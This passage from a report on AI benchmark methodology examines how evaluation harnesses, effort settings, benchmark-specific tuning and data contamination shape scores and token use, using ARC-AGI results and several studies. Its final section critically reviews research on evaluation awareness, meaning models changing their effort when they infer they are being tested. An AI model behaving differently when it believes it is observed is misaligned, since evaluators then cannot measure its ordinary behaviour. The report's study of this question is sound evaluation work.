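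Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize bases its official scores on a semi-private set of 55 other games. The benchmark's paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder. Either way, a score on one set can't replace a score on the other.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn

ARC Prize originally tested every model on ARC-AGI-3 in one deliberately plain harness, with the same short system prompt and no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. ARC Prize had already read 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to see where they went wrong (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI did the same with Sol and concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion. It published its findings in July 2026 in *How enabling two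 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. This raises the effort per step and can also raise the number of steps. Suppose Sol works out that clicking a grey cell turns a bridge, and plans to turn the bridge twice and then cross it. After the first click, it receives only the new grid, its past moves and the brief notes it wrote beside them. If those notes leave out the rule and the plan, Sol has to infer the rule again from the grids. That takes more reasoning tokens, and Sol may arrive at a different rule and drop the plan halfway.

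The harness also used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history had room for at most about 42 grids. Games can last much longer, and one of GPT-6 Astra's replays goes past 700 frames. In a long game, Sol therefore lost its early actions and their results as well as its early thinking.

OpenAI instead ran the games through its Responses API with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, as they are in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score on the public games at max effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

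Both of these scores come from the public games, whereas the official 7.8% comes from the semi-private ones, so comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would make a threefold gain look fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. However, ARC Prize measured the Opus score on the semi-private games, in its own harness, and only at high effort because it had little time for testing (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The two scores differ in games, harness and effort setting, so they don't show which model is better.

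OpenAI's published scores are for both features together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI reports that Sol thought for less time before each action once it retained its reasoning, and that compaction raised the score further with fewer output tokens, but it gives no figures for either change alone. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, although ARC Prize later measured a large harness effect itself, on a newer model.

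Sol used about six times as many output tokens in the official harness but scored only about a third as much. An evaluator who relied on token counts alone to judge whether the score carried over might have assumed that the official test inflated it by letting the model work harder. The Claude Code bug that dropped old reasoning caused similar symptoms in a product.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

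In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and adds the difference between the two harnesses' scores.

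| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The effort setting moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than at max in the Standard harness. The effects of the harness and the effort setting depend heavily on each other. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised the score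 by 36 points at max effort and by 81 at low.

Scores in the Provider Adapter harness varied little between effort settings, partly because Astra solved almost everything at every setting, which left little for more reasoning to improve. The scores might diverge again on harder games. The results therefore support only the conclusion that Astra, with its provider's memory features, does not need a high effort setting for games of this difficulty.

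In both harnesses, the max run was the cheapest and the run without reasoning was the most expensive. In the Provider Adapter harness, the cost fell with every step up in effort, by 26% in total from none to max. In the Standard harness, it fell less regularly but by more, 48% overall. This is probably because a model that thinks more before each action needs fewer actions, so it rereads the whole history fewer times. As an invented example, suppose a game takes 500 actions without reasoning, and each action costs 9 cents for input and 1 cent for output, for a total of $50. If max effort raises the output cost to 4 cents per action but cuts the number of actions to 200, the total falls to $26.

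A user who chose a lower setting to save money would have paid more on these games for a worse result. Starting at low effort and raising it after a failure would not have saved money either, because that method relies on the low-effort run being cheaper.

**Astra scored lower at low effort than with reasoning off.** In the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning set to none. Each score comes from a single run, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if every game scored either 0 or 100%, the difference between two averages over 55 games would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the gap is 18. A possible cause is that the harness carried forward the model's visible reply but not its private reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the reply, which remained available on the next turn. At low effort, some of that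 thinking would have been in the private reasoning that the harness dropped. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol.

The same row gives reason to doubt that retained reasoning explains the whole gain. With reasoning set to none, there should be little or no reasoning to retain, yet the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 61.5 points. Either compaction or some other difference between the harnesses caused most of the gain at that setting, or Astra reasoned despite the setting, as GPT-5 sometimes did in ReasonLab. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

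ARC Prize also compared the 167 cases, including some from public games, in which both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. Comparing only solved games excludes runs in which the model was stuck and wasting tokens. However, 80 games at six settings would make 480 pairs, so the figures probably describe the easier third of them.

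### Tools, errors and stopping rules

Tools can replace reasoning with computation. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote several programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote one to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. A model without tools has to work these things out move by move in its reasoning tokens, or try moves in the game. ARC Prize warns that PRO-LONG results describe the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

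The harness can have a very large effect on the score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness in which Claude Opus 5 could use a command line, search text and edit files. The harness wrote each board to a file and logged the whole game, so the model could look up any earlier position instead of holding it in its context window. It called the model only when the queue of planned actions was empty, so one call could cover several actions. According to ARC Prize's original system prompt, its harness executes only the final action in each reply. Counting model calls would therefore be a poor way to compare effort per action between the two harnesses. The developers report a score of 99.95%, which isn't directly comparable with the model's official 30.2% because ARC Prize measured that score itself under its own conditions.

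More tools and more spending do not guarantee a better result. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two harnesses that update the agent's skills as it plays, using the same model and the same connection to the public games. Karten's own harness, also called Continual Harness, scored 20.54% for $774. Hermes, which has built-in tools for code, files, memory and search, scored 8.25% for $5,674. Cost was therefore a poor measure of useful effort in this comparison. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the results do not show which feature caused the gap, and Karten was testing his own harness against a rival.

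Long reasoning makes some errors more likely, so the way a harness handles errors can affect scores at high effort. ARC Prize sees more timeouts and failed retries at higher effort settings, and it sometimes omits a setting from its results for this reason and explains why. A harness that scores every timeout as a failure will make high effort look worse than it is. In an experiment on the companies that host open-weight models, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Some hosts rejected many requests for exceeding a rate limit, and their scores fell substantially even though the model was the same.

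Epoch AI also found a case in which the effort setting never reached the model. When Epoch requested gpt-oss-120b from Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Anyone who tested only that route would have concluded that effort doesn't affect the model's performance.

The interface can change a model's score even when every request succeeds. OpenAI reports that its Responses API improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3% over the older Chat Completions interface, which many evaluators use because almost every provider supports it. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer.

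Stopping rules determine how many steps the effort figure includes. The UK AISI study described earlier let models submit up to 999 answers, while most products give the user the answer and wait. ARC Prize ends a level when the model wins or uses up its actions. Its policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that, so the cap can't have applied to them. The stopping reason recorded for each run is better evidence that a limit was in force than the written policy.

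### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which harness gives the right score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two arguments for a minimal harness. First, the benchmark should measure general intelligence, and a person who walks into the test centre can learn the games without special software, so a future general AI should be able to do the same. Second, people can put their own insight into a harness. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness written with a few public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. If every model uses the same minimal harness, differences in score should come from the models.

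OpenAI replies that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. It trains and deploys its models to reason in private messages that stay in the history. A harness that deletes those messages tests the model under conditions that it was not trained for and that ChatGPT and Codex users do not normally encounter. OpenAI says it had already traced at least one other surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning. It recommends that people comparing models use the same settings as its products.

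The disagreement is about whether retained reasoning counts as outside help. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, says it does not. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any API user can turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. The benchmark's paper partly supports this view, since it predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would move behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did when OpenAI built it into o1. Retained reasoning seems to be another example.

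The common harness also doesn't treat all models equally. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by using an older type of interface that lacked features the Claude API already offered. Even with identical software, a model that writes its plans in the visible reply loses less than one that reasons in private. A score from the Provider Adapter harness, however, measures the model together with its company's memory software, so a difference between two companies' scores could come from either. This matters to researchers who want to compare the models themselves, though it may not matter to a buyer who gets both from the same company.

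ARC Prize decided to publish both results, labelled separately, because they measure different things. This is the right decision for readers who want to know whether a score carries over to their own use, since users have different harnesses too. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to someone who works in Codex. A developer whose software sends back only the visible text after each call is closer to the Standard harness, and can expect the model to lose its plans in the same way. Epoch AI similarly recommends testing coding agents in a standard harness to compare models, and in leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

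Publishing scores from both harnesses helps only if each score is labeled with its harness. Constantin reports that many people, and the outlet's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one. In the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness, so readers have to look it up elsewhere before comparing scores. In November 2026 it listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

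### Swapping one component at a time

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons changed several harness components at once, so they can measure a harness's overall effect but not which components caused it. An evaluator with access to both the benchmark harness and the product's settings can learn more with the following procedure.

1. List every difference between the two harnesses: system prompt, tools, interface, treatment of old reasoning, treatment of long histories, limits, retries and stopping rule. Keep the model version, effort setting and tasks fixed.
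2. Run the benchmark harness several times on each task to learn how much its results vary by chance.
3. Change one component to the product's version, run the tasks again, and change it back before moving to the next.
4. Check in the logs that each change took effect. Compaction, for example, does nothing on tasks too short to fill the context window, and an effort setting may get lost on the way to the model.
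5. Record the score, the number of steps, the output tokens per step and the total cost.
6. Repeat the most important changes at a second effort setting, because the first may give a quite different answer. In the Astra runs, an evaluator who tested only at max would have found less than half the harness effect that existed at low.
7. Run the tasks with all the product's components together. If the separate changes don't account for the total difference, some components interact or the list is incomplete.

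Some harness components should be tested together. Retained reasoning makes the history longer, so a harness that truncates the history can drop old observations sooner. Retaining reasoning may therefore help much more when compaction is also on. The table gives invented results for a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, with retained reasoning and compaction each on or off.

| Old reasoning | Long history | Score | Actions per game | Output tokens per action | Output tokens per game |
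|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | Truncated | 20% | 300 | 2,000 | 600,000 |
| Retained | Truncated | 30% | 250 | 800 | 200,000 |
| Discarded | Compacted | 22% | 280 | 1,900 | 532,000 |
| Retained | Compacted | 40% | 200 | 600 | 120,000 |

Retaining reasoning and using compaction together cut output tokens by a factor of 5. Fewer actions account for a factor of 1.5 and less output per action for a factor of 3.3. Retaining reasoning cuts tokens by a factor of 3 on its own and 4.4 with compaction on. Compaction alone saves only about 11% of the tokens and adds 2 points to the score, so an evaluator who tested it only by itself might have dismissed it. With retained reasoning, it saves 40% and adds 10 points.

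Testing all four combinations at two effort settings takes eight sets of runs. At the prices ARC Prize paid for Astra, that would cost well over $100,000 on the full semi-private set, so most evaluators would have to use fewer games or a cheaper model. Using fewer games is usually the better way to save money, because the same harness may affect a cheaper model differently, just as it affected GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 differently in GameLogicBench.

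## Tuning a model or its setup for a benchmark

Retained reasoning and compaction are useful on any long task, so a developer who turns them on for ARC-AGI-3 is using general features. Other changes help mainly on the benchmark, such as training the model on similar tasks, writing a prompt or harness for particular items, choosing the best of several configurations or attempts, or submitting a version that differs from the released one. Each of these changes can raise or lower effort, so the direction of an effort gap doesn't show which one caused it.

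| Practice | Why effort may fall | Why effort may rise | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on similar tasks | The model already knows the format and the usual solutions | Training rewards long reasoning on this type of task | Knowledge of the format that the prompt didn't supply |
| Prompt or harness for particular items | The instructions contain part of the solution | The harness adds searches or checks that suit those items | Huge gains on some items and none on others |
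| Best of several configurations or attempts | A cheap configuration happens to win | Every attempt uses tokens, including the discarded ones | A lower score on a rerun, or missing runs |
| Different version | The tested version answers more briefly | The tested version gets more computation than customers can buy | A different model name, or a configuration that nobody sells |

### The o3 preview and the released o3

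OpenAI's o3 preview is the best-known case, and it combines several of these practices. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test the model on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark where each task requires working out the rule that links a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. On 100 semi-private tasks, the preview scored 75.7% in a low-compute configuration and 87.5% in a high-compute one. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 53.5% on a different private set, under strict limits on computation.

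The high-compute run cost about $346,000, or 172 times the $2,012 for the low-compute run, according to Pfister and Jud's *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, reports that the low-compute run used 6 samples per task and 33.5 million tokens in total, while the high-compute run used 1,024 samples per task and 5.7 billion tokens. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the additional computation went into more attempts at each task rather than longer reasoning. The score rose by about 1.6 points for each doubling of the cost.

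OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly, although some indirect exposure was likely. It also tuned the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer customers the preview's level of computation.

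| Version | Configuration | Score on the semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | High compute | 87.5% |
| o3 preview | Low compute | 75.7% |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% |

At medium effort, the released model failed to return an answer on seven tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it returned only 37 answers, 82% of them correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because earlier answers were more often correct, and the missing tasks tended to be ones weaker configurations also failed.

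Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from differences in the model, its training and the computation used. The preview's training probably didn't include the scored tasks, which the organisers had written for 2024 and kept off the internet, but it would have given the model practice with the format and common types of rule. The December scores were badly misleading for someone deciding whether to buy o3. They were a better guide to where the technology was going, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later at $11.64 per task. According to the survey, most of the reduction in cost came from running fewer samples.

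The benchmarked version of a model can also differ from the released one when nobody has deliberately changed the amount of computation. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous replies. Meta had tuned that experimental version for conversation, and it tended to write longer replies than the downloadable version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

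The experimental model had a different name, so a careful reader could have spotted the substitution. An evaluator who uses an API can check the model's name on every call. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) recorded both the model requested and the model the provider reported using, and treated any mismatch as a departure from the planned test. A matching name doesn't guarantee that two products use an identical model. OpenAI, for example, uses a slightly different version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats.

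### Harnesses written for particular games

ARC Prize's main evidence on item-specific tuning is the harness experiment it also cites to defend its minimal official harness. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. The results mentioned earlier came from a harness named Duke, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but made no difference on BP35.

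*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the harnesses' gains on games their builders had seen did not transfer to games they hadn't. The example doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper names. If the builders of the Duke harness had never seen TR87, it transferred extremely well to one new game and not at all to another. The result is good evidence that a gain on one game doesn't reliably predict a gain on the next, but weaker evidence that the builders' familiarity with a game caused the gain.

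There are no effort figures for those runs. In an extreme case, the foundation published a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. It needs no reasoning, so an evaluator who checked the tokens as well as the score would notice at once. Other kinds of tuning are harder to spot. A prompt that explains one rule of a game might halve the reasoning, while a harness that searches every route through a maze could add hundreds of tool calls.

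For this reason, ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. It also reversed the proportions of its earlier benchmark, which had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games' mechanics are mostly different from those of the public games.

### Choosing the best of several results

Developers normally try several configurations, but reporting only the best score exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose ten configurations each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and a developer runs each once on 100 tasks. Each score will have a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone, so the best of the ten will average about 58%. On new tasks the winner will fall back to about 50% because it never had a real advantage, while its token use should stay about the same. OpenAI reports "the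 maximum at any effort" for GPT-6 Astra, which can create the same bias, but the bias is probably small because there are only a few effort levels and the differences between them are large.

Keeping the best of several attempts at each task also increases the effort spent. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time. Counting only the successful attempt's tokens understates the effort by a factor of about four.

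Developers can also choose a poor setup when they rely on public tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a competition entry whose author found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The entry's best run used a profile that turned off all the entry's extra machinery.

Competition rules can push developers towards low-effort configurations. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, entrants have four graphics processors for 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens in that time, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test inputs. The rules allow two answers per input, but there isn't time for two long attempts at each. A developer who tunes a system to these limits may choose a reasoning cap that is needlessly low for someone with more hardware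 or fewer problems.

Selecting which tasks to report has a similar effect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on more. The two groups contain different systems, so the gap doesn't measure cherry-picking directly, but small task sets make it easier to get a high score through luck or selection.

### Training on similar tasks

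*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes task contamination, which is training on a benchmark's type of task, from test data contamination, which is training on its answers. In the paper's example of task contamination, a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style may still need several steps of reasoning to answer the next one, but a model that has seen 10,000 may be able to answer by completing a familiar pattern.

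Developers can produce such practice material automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines a loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. Millions of puzzles could cover the benchmark's range of tasks so thoroughly that the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. It cites a passage from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning in which the model correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC tasks use, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The passage shows that the model had learned the format, but not how much this raised its score.

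One system in the survey built a library of 538 small programs from 1,000 training tasks. This preparation reduced its language-model calls from 36 to 10 per task. Its developer described the method openly, and nothing about it is improper, but a buyer who expected 10 calls per task on unrelated work would underestimate the cost.

### Whether short reasoning marks a memorised answer

If a model can recall an answer, it may not need to reason about the problem. In Moon's preliminary runs with problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two problems from 2025 with about 10 output tokens each, which left no room for hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, which was held after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. This suggests that the model recalled the 2025 answers, but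 there are only two pairs, and problems in the same position aren't necessarily equally hard.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (*Token Budget Saturation*, 2026) tested a small open model (7 billion parameters) on 200 AIME problems from 1983–2024 and all 30 from 2025, which were released after the model was trained. Each run could use up to 10,000 tokens.

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
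|---|---|---|
| Finished reasoning within the limit | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when it finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when it didn't finish | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |

The model ran out of tokens more often on the new problems. Oladri and colleagues attribute this to the new problems being harder or less familiar, not to the model having memorised answers to the old ones, because it was at least as accurate on the new problems when it finished. They suspect that it had partly memorised the few old problems it got right without finishing. That evidence is weak, since a true rate of 6.6% would produce no correct answers in 19 runs about 27% of the time. When the model finished an old problem, it used 4,889 tokens on average, even though some of these problems had been public for decades.

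How closely a problem resembles a model's training data can affect how long the model reasons, even if it hasn't memorised the answer. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve them. On new mazes from the same generator, the model wrote longer reasoning when the algorithm needed more steps. On mazes of a different style, this relationship vanished. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which reports on the same line of work, puts the correlation outside the training distribution at 0.02. The model did badly even on empty grids, the easiest problems, finding a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. This model learned by imitating search steps, so commercial reasoning models may behave differently. The result still shows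 that a model can reason less on a test than in real use simply because the test problems resemble its training data.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence on leaked questions. The researchers deliberately trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean training. At first, a detection method based on how much probability the model assigns to its own responses could partly distinguish leaked questions from the rest, scoring 75% where chance is 50%. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning on other problems, its score fell to 51%. In similarly trained models, the inflated benchmark scores largely remained.

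Wang and colleagues also found that average response length changed little during the reinforcement learning. They didn't compare response lengths for leaked and unleaked questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaked ones got shorter reasoning. But there is no obvious reason why a model that learns a leaked question together with a long worked solution would answer briefly. Leaked answers can even raise effort, as when GPT-5.6 Sol repaired a fault and then made more calls to find the official fix.

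Short reasoning is not a reliable sign of a memorised answer, because a model may also answer briefly when the question is easy or when it has done the computation without writing it out. Long reasoning doesn't rule out memorisation either. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that models slipped into familiar but unsuitable patterns, and that in wrong solutions these patterns became more common as the reasoning went on.

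Unusually short, correct answers are still worth checking. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suggests two ways to edit the question. The first changes its meaning slightly so that the correct answer changes too, and a model that recalls the old answer will tend to repeat it. The second rewords the question without changing its meaning, which should make no difference to a model that works the answer out. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made the first kind of edit to known puzzles, and even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the same altered problem appeared in a new setting, so the familiar wording was part of the cause.

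### Testing the gain on held-out tasks

An evaluator can separate legitimate configuration from item-specific tuning by checking whether the gain and the effort profile both persist on held-out tasks, which the developer has not seen. The evaluator needs to run a plain setup and the tuned one on both familiar and held-out tasks. The results below are invented.

| Setup | Familiar tasks | Fresh tasks | Share of the gain that persists |
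|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40%, 20,000 tokens | 35%, 22,000 tokens | – |
| With retained reasoning | 60%, 12,000 tokens | 54%, 13,000 tokens | 95% |
| With hints for particular items | 90%, 3,000 tokens | 36%, 22,000 tokens | 2% |
| Luckiest of several plain setups | 48%, 20,000 tokens | 35%, 22,000 tokens | 0% |

Retained reasoning adds 20 points on familiar tasks and 19 on fresh ones, and cuts tokens by about 40% on both, so it is a legitimate configuration. The hints add 50 points and cut tokens by 85% on familiar tasks, but both advantages disappear on fresh ones. The lucky setup also loses its gain on fresh tasks, so scores alone can't distinguish tuning from luck. Token counts help because the lucky setup's token use relative to the plain setup doesn't change.

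The plain setup matters because fresh tasks may be harder. Here every setup scores lower on them, including the one with a real improvement. To account for this when it verifies a submission, ARC Prize allows the public and semi-private scores to differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. In the survey, ARC-AGI-1 scores dropped by an average of 10.8 points from public to semi-private tasks, and one system's score dropped by 37.8.

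A heavily engineered system can pass, or nearly pass, this kind of test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that combined several companies' models and scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The difference of 3.2 points is just outside the current allowance. However, the semi-private run lacked repeated code testing, because the privacy mode disabled tools, and it had many API failures. The system still scored almost 30 points more than GPT-5.2 at high effort, so the gain held on new puzzles of the same kind, but it cost 28 times as much per task ($38.99 instead of $1.39).

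Held-out tasks lose their value if developers can learn from them. ARC Prize requires providers not to retain the semi-private tasks that pass through their APIs, and does not let them use its tests for repeated rounds of improvement. It also acknowledges that some leakage is possible and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

An evaluator can't detect tuning for a whole type of task by testing on new items of that type. A model that has trained on a million coloured-grid puzzles may do well on fresh ones and gain nothing elsewhere. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem in their contaminated models, which also became more confident on unseen questions similar to the leaked ones. An evaluator therefore needs a second held-out set drawn from users' actual work. A model trained heavily on repair tasks may be an excellent choice for a company that repairs software,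 if its success rate and token use hold up on the faults the company repairs.

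## Whether models reason longer when a task looks like a test

Even when the model, effort setting and harness are the same, a benchmark prompt is usually worded differently from a user's request. A user might type "what's 4,817 × 936?", while a benchmark might number the question, ask for the working and mention that a program will grade the answer. If the model reasons for longer on the benchmark version, four explanations are possible.

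- **Instruction:** the prompt asks for more work, such as written steps or a check of the result.
- **Format:** the prompt resembles the tasks on which the developer trained the model to reason at length. Numbered questions with one checkable answer are common in that training, so they may lead to long reasoning out of habit.
- **Difficulty:** the benchmark version is harder, for example because it has larger numbers or more conditions.
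- **Belief:** the model treats the situation as a test and changes how hard it works for that reason.

A model may reason longer on a benchmark than in real use because of its instructions, the difficulty of the tasks, or a belief that it is being tested. Only the last is evaluation awareness. The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. If an instruction produced the longer reasoning, users who want the same effect can copy the instruction. If the tasks differ in difficulty, evaluators can use the same tasks in both settings. But if the belief changes effort, evaluators can't observe ordinary effort in any test that the model recognises.

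### Paired prompts on GPT-OSS-20B

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared test-like and everyday wording using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt. The test version had exam-style headings and a careful tone, and usually asked the model to show its work. The real-world version was casual and usually asked for the answer alone. They ran both versions at medium and high reasoning effort, which gave four combinations for each of six scenarios.

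The maths scenario had 50 runs per cell. The tasks included long multiplication, converting numbers between bases and finding the day of the week for a date, so a program could check every answer.

| Effort setting | Reasoning length, test framing | Reasoning length, real-world framing | Difference | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,249 characters | 886 characters | +363 | +0.02 |
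| High | 1,025 characters | 729 characters | +296 | +0.12 |

The test framing made the measured reasoning about 41% longer at both medium and high effort. Accuracy rose by one correct answer out of 50 at medium effort and by six at high effort. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on each difference could be as large as 20 percentage points, so even the 12-point gain at high effort may be due to chance.

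Longer reasoning was also a poor predictor of which tasks improved. Across individual tasks, the correlation between the change in length and the change in accuracy was about 0.07 at medium and 0.27 at high. At high, the change in length accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in the change in accuracy.

The main problem with the comparison is that the test framing asked for step-by-step reasoning and the real-world framing asked for only the answer. A model that cannot recognise tests would still write more when asked to show its work. Ahmed and colleagues define evaluation awareness as the shifts in length, caution and formatting that occur when a model infers that it is in a test, but they measure only the shifts, not whether the model made that inference. Their index averages the increase in reasoning length, the increase in hedging and the drop in replies that contain only a number,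 so any prompt that asks for steps will tend to score high on it.

The other scenarios also suggest that the instruction mattered most. The table shows the extra reasoning under the framing the researchers labelled test-like.

| Scenario | What this framing asked for | What the other framing asked for | Runs per cell | Extra characters, medium / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Steps | Answer only | 50 | +363 / +296 |
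| Watched reasoning | Steps, which somebody "will" review | Answer only, as briefly as possible | 24 | +1,296 / +1,111 |
| Urdu headings | Steps, in formal Urdu | Answer only, in English | 24 | +493 / +145 |
| Praise | Caution | Confident, concise answers | 24 | +547 / +546 |
| Citations | Exactly three references | Up to three, or an admission of uncertainty | 20 | +136 / +3 |
| Code repair | Corrected code only | Corrected code only | 19 | not reported |

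The difference was largest where the two instructions about length were furthest apart. In the citation scenario, where neither framing was mainly about showing steps, the difference almost vanished at high effort. In code repair, both versions called for a single block of code, and the model wrote longer replies under the real-world framing because it more often added an explanation. Both versions of the praise scenario used the same maths problems and specified what kind of answer would earn praise. Changing the kind of praise alone added almost 550 characters, more than the test framing added in the main maths scenario.

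It is also unclear what the researchers counted. Their appendix defines reasoning length as the visible steps in the reply, but other parts of the paper describe it as hidden reasoning. If the count covers only visible steps, telling a model to show its steps raises the count even when the model does no additional reasoning. The count averaged 729 and 886 characters under an instruction to give only the answer, which suggests that it includes at least some hidden text.

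Oddly, reasoning was also about 18% shorter at high effort than at medium under both framings. The limit of 2,048 (presumably tokens) on each generation may have distorted the figures by cutting off the longest responses. The researchers also used one random seed throughout, so the results don't show how much length varies between repeats of the same prompt.

The study shows that wording typical of tests can make a small model write more without making it much more accurate, but it doesn't establish that the model wrote more because it believed it was being tested.

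### A two-by-two experiment

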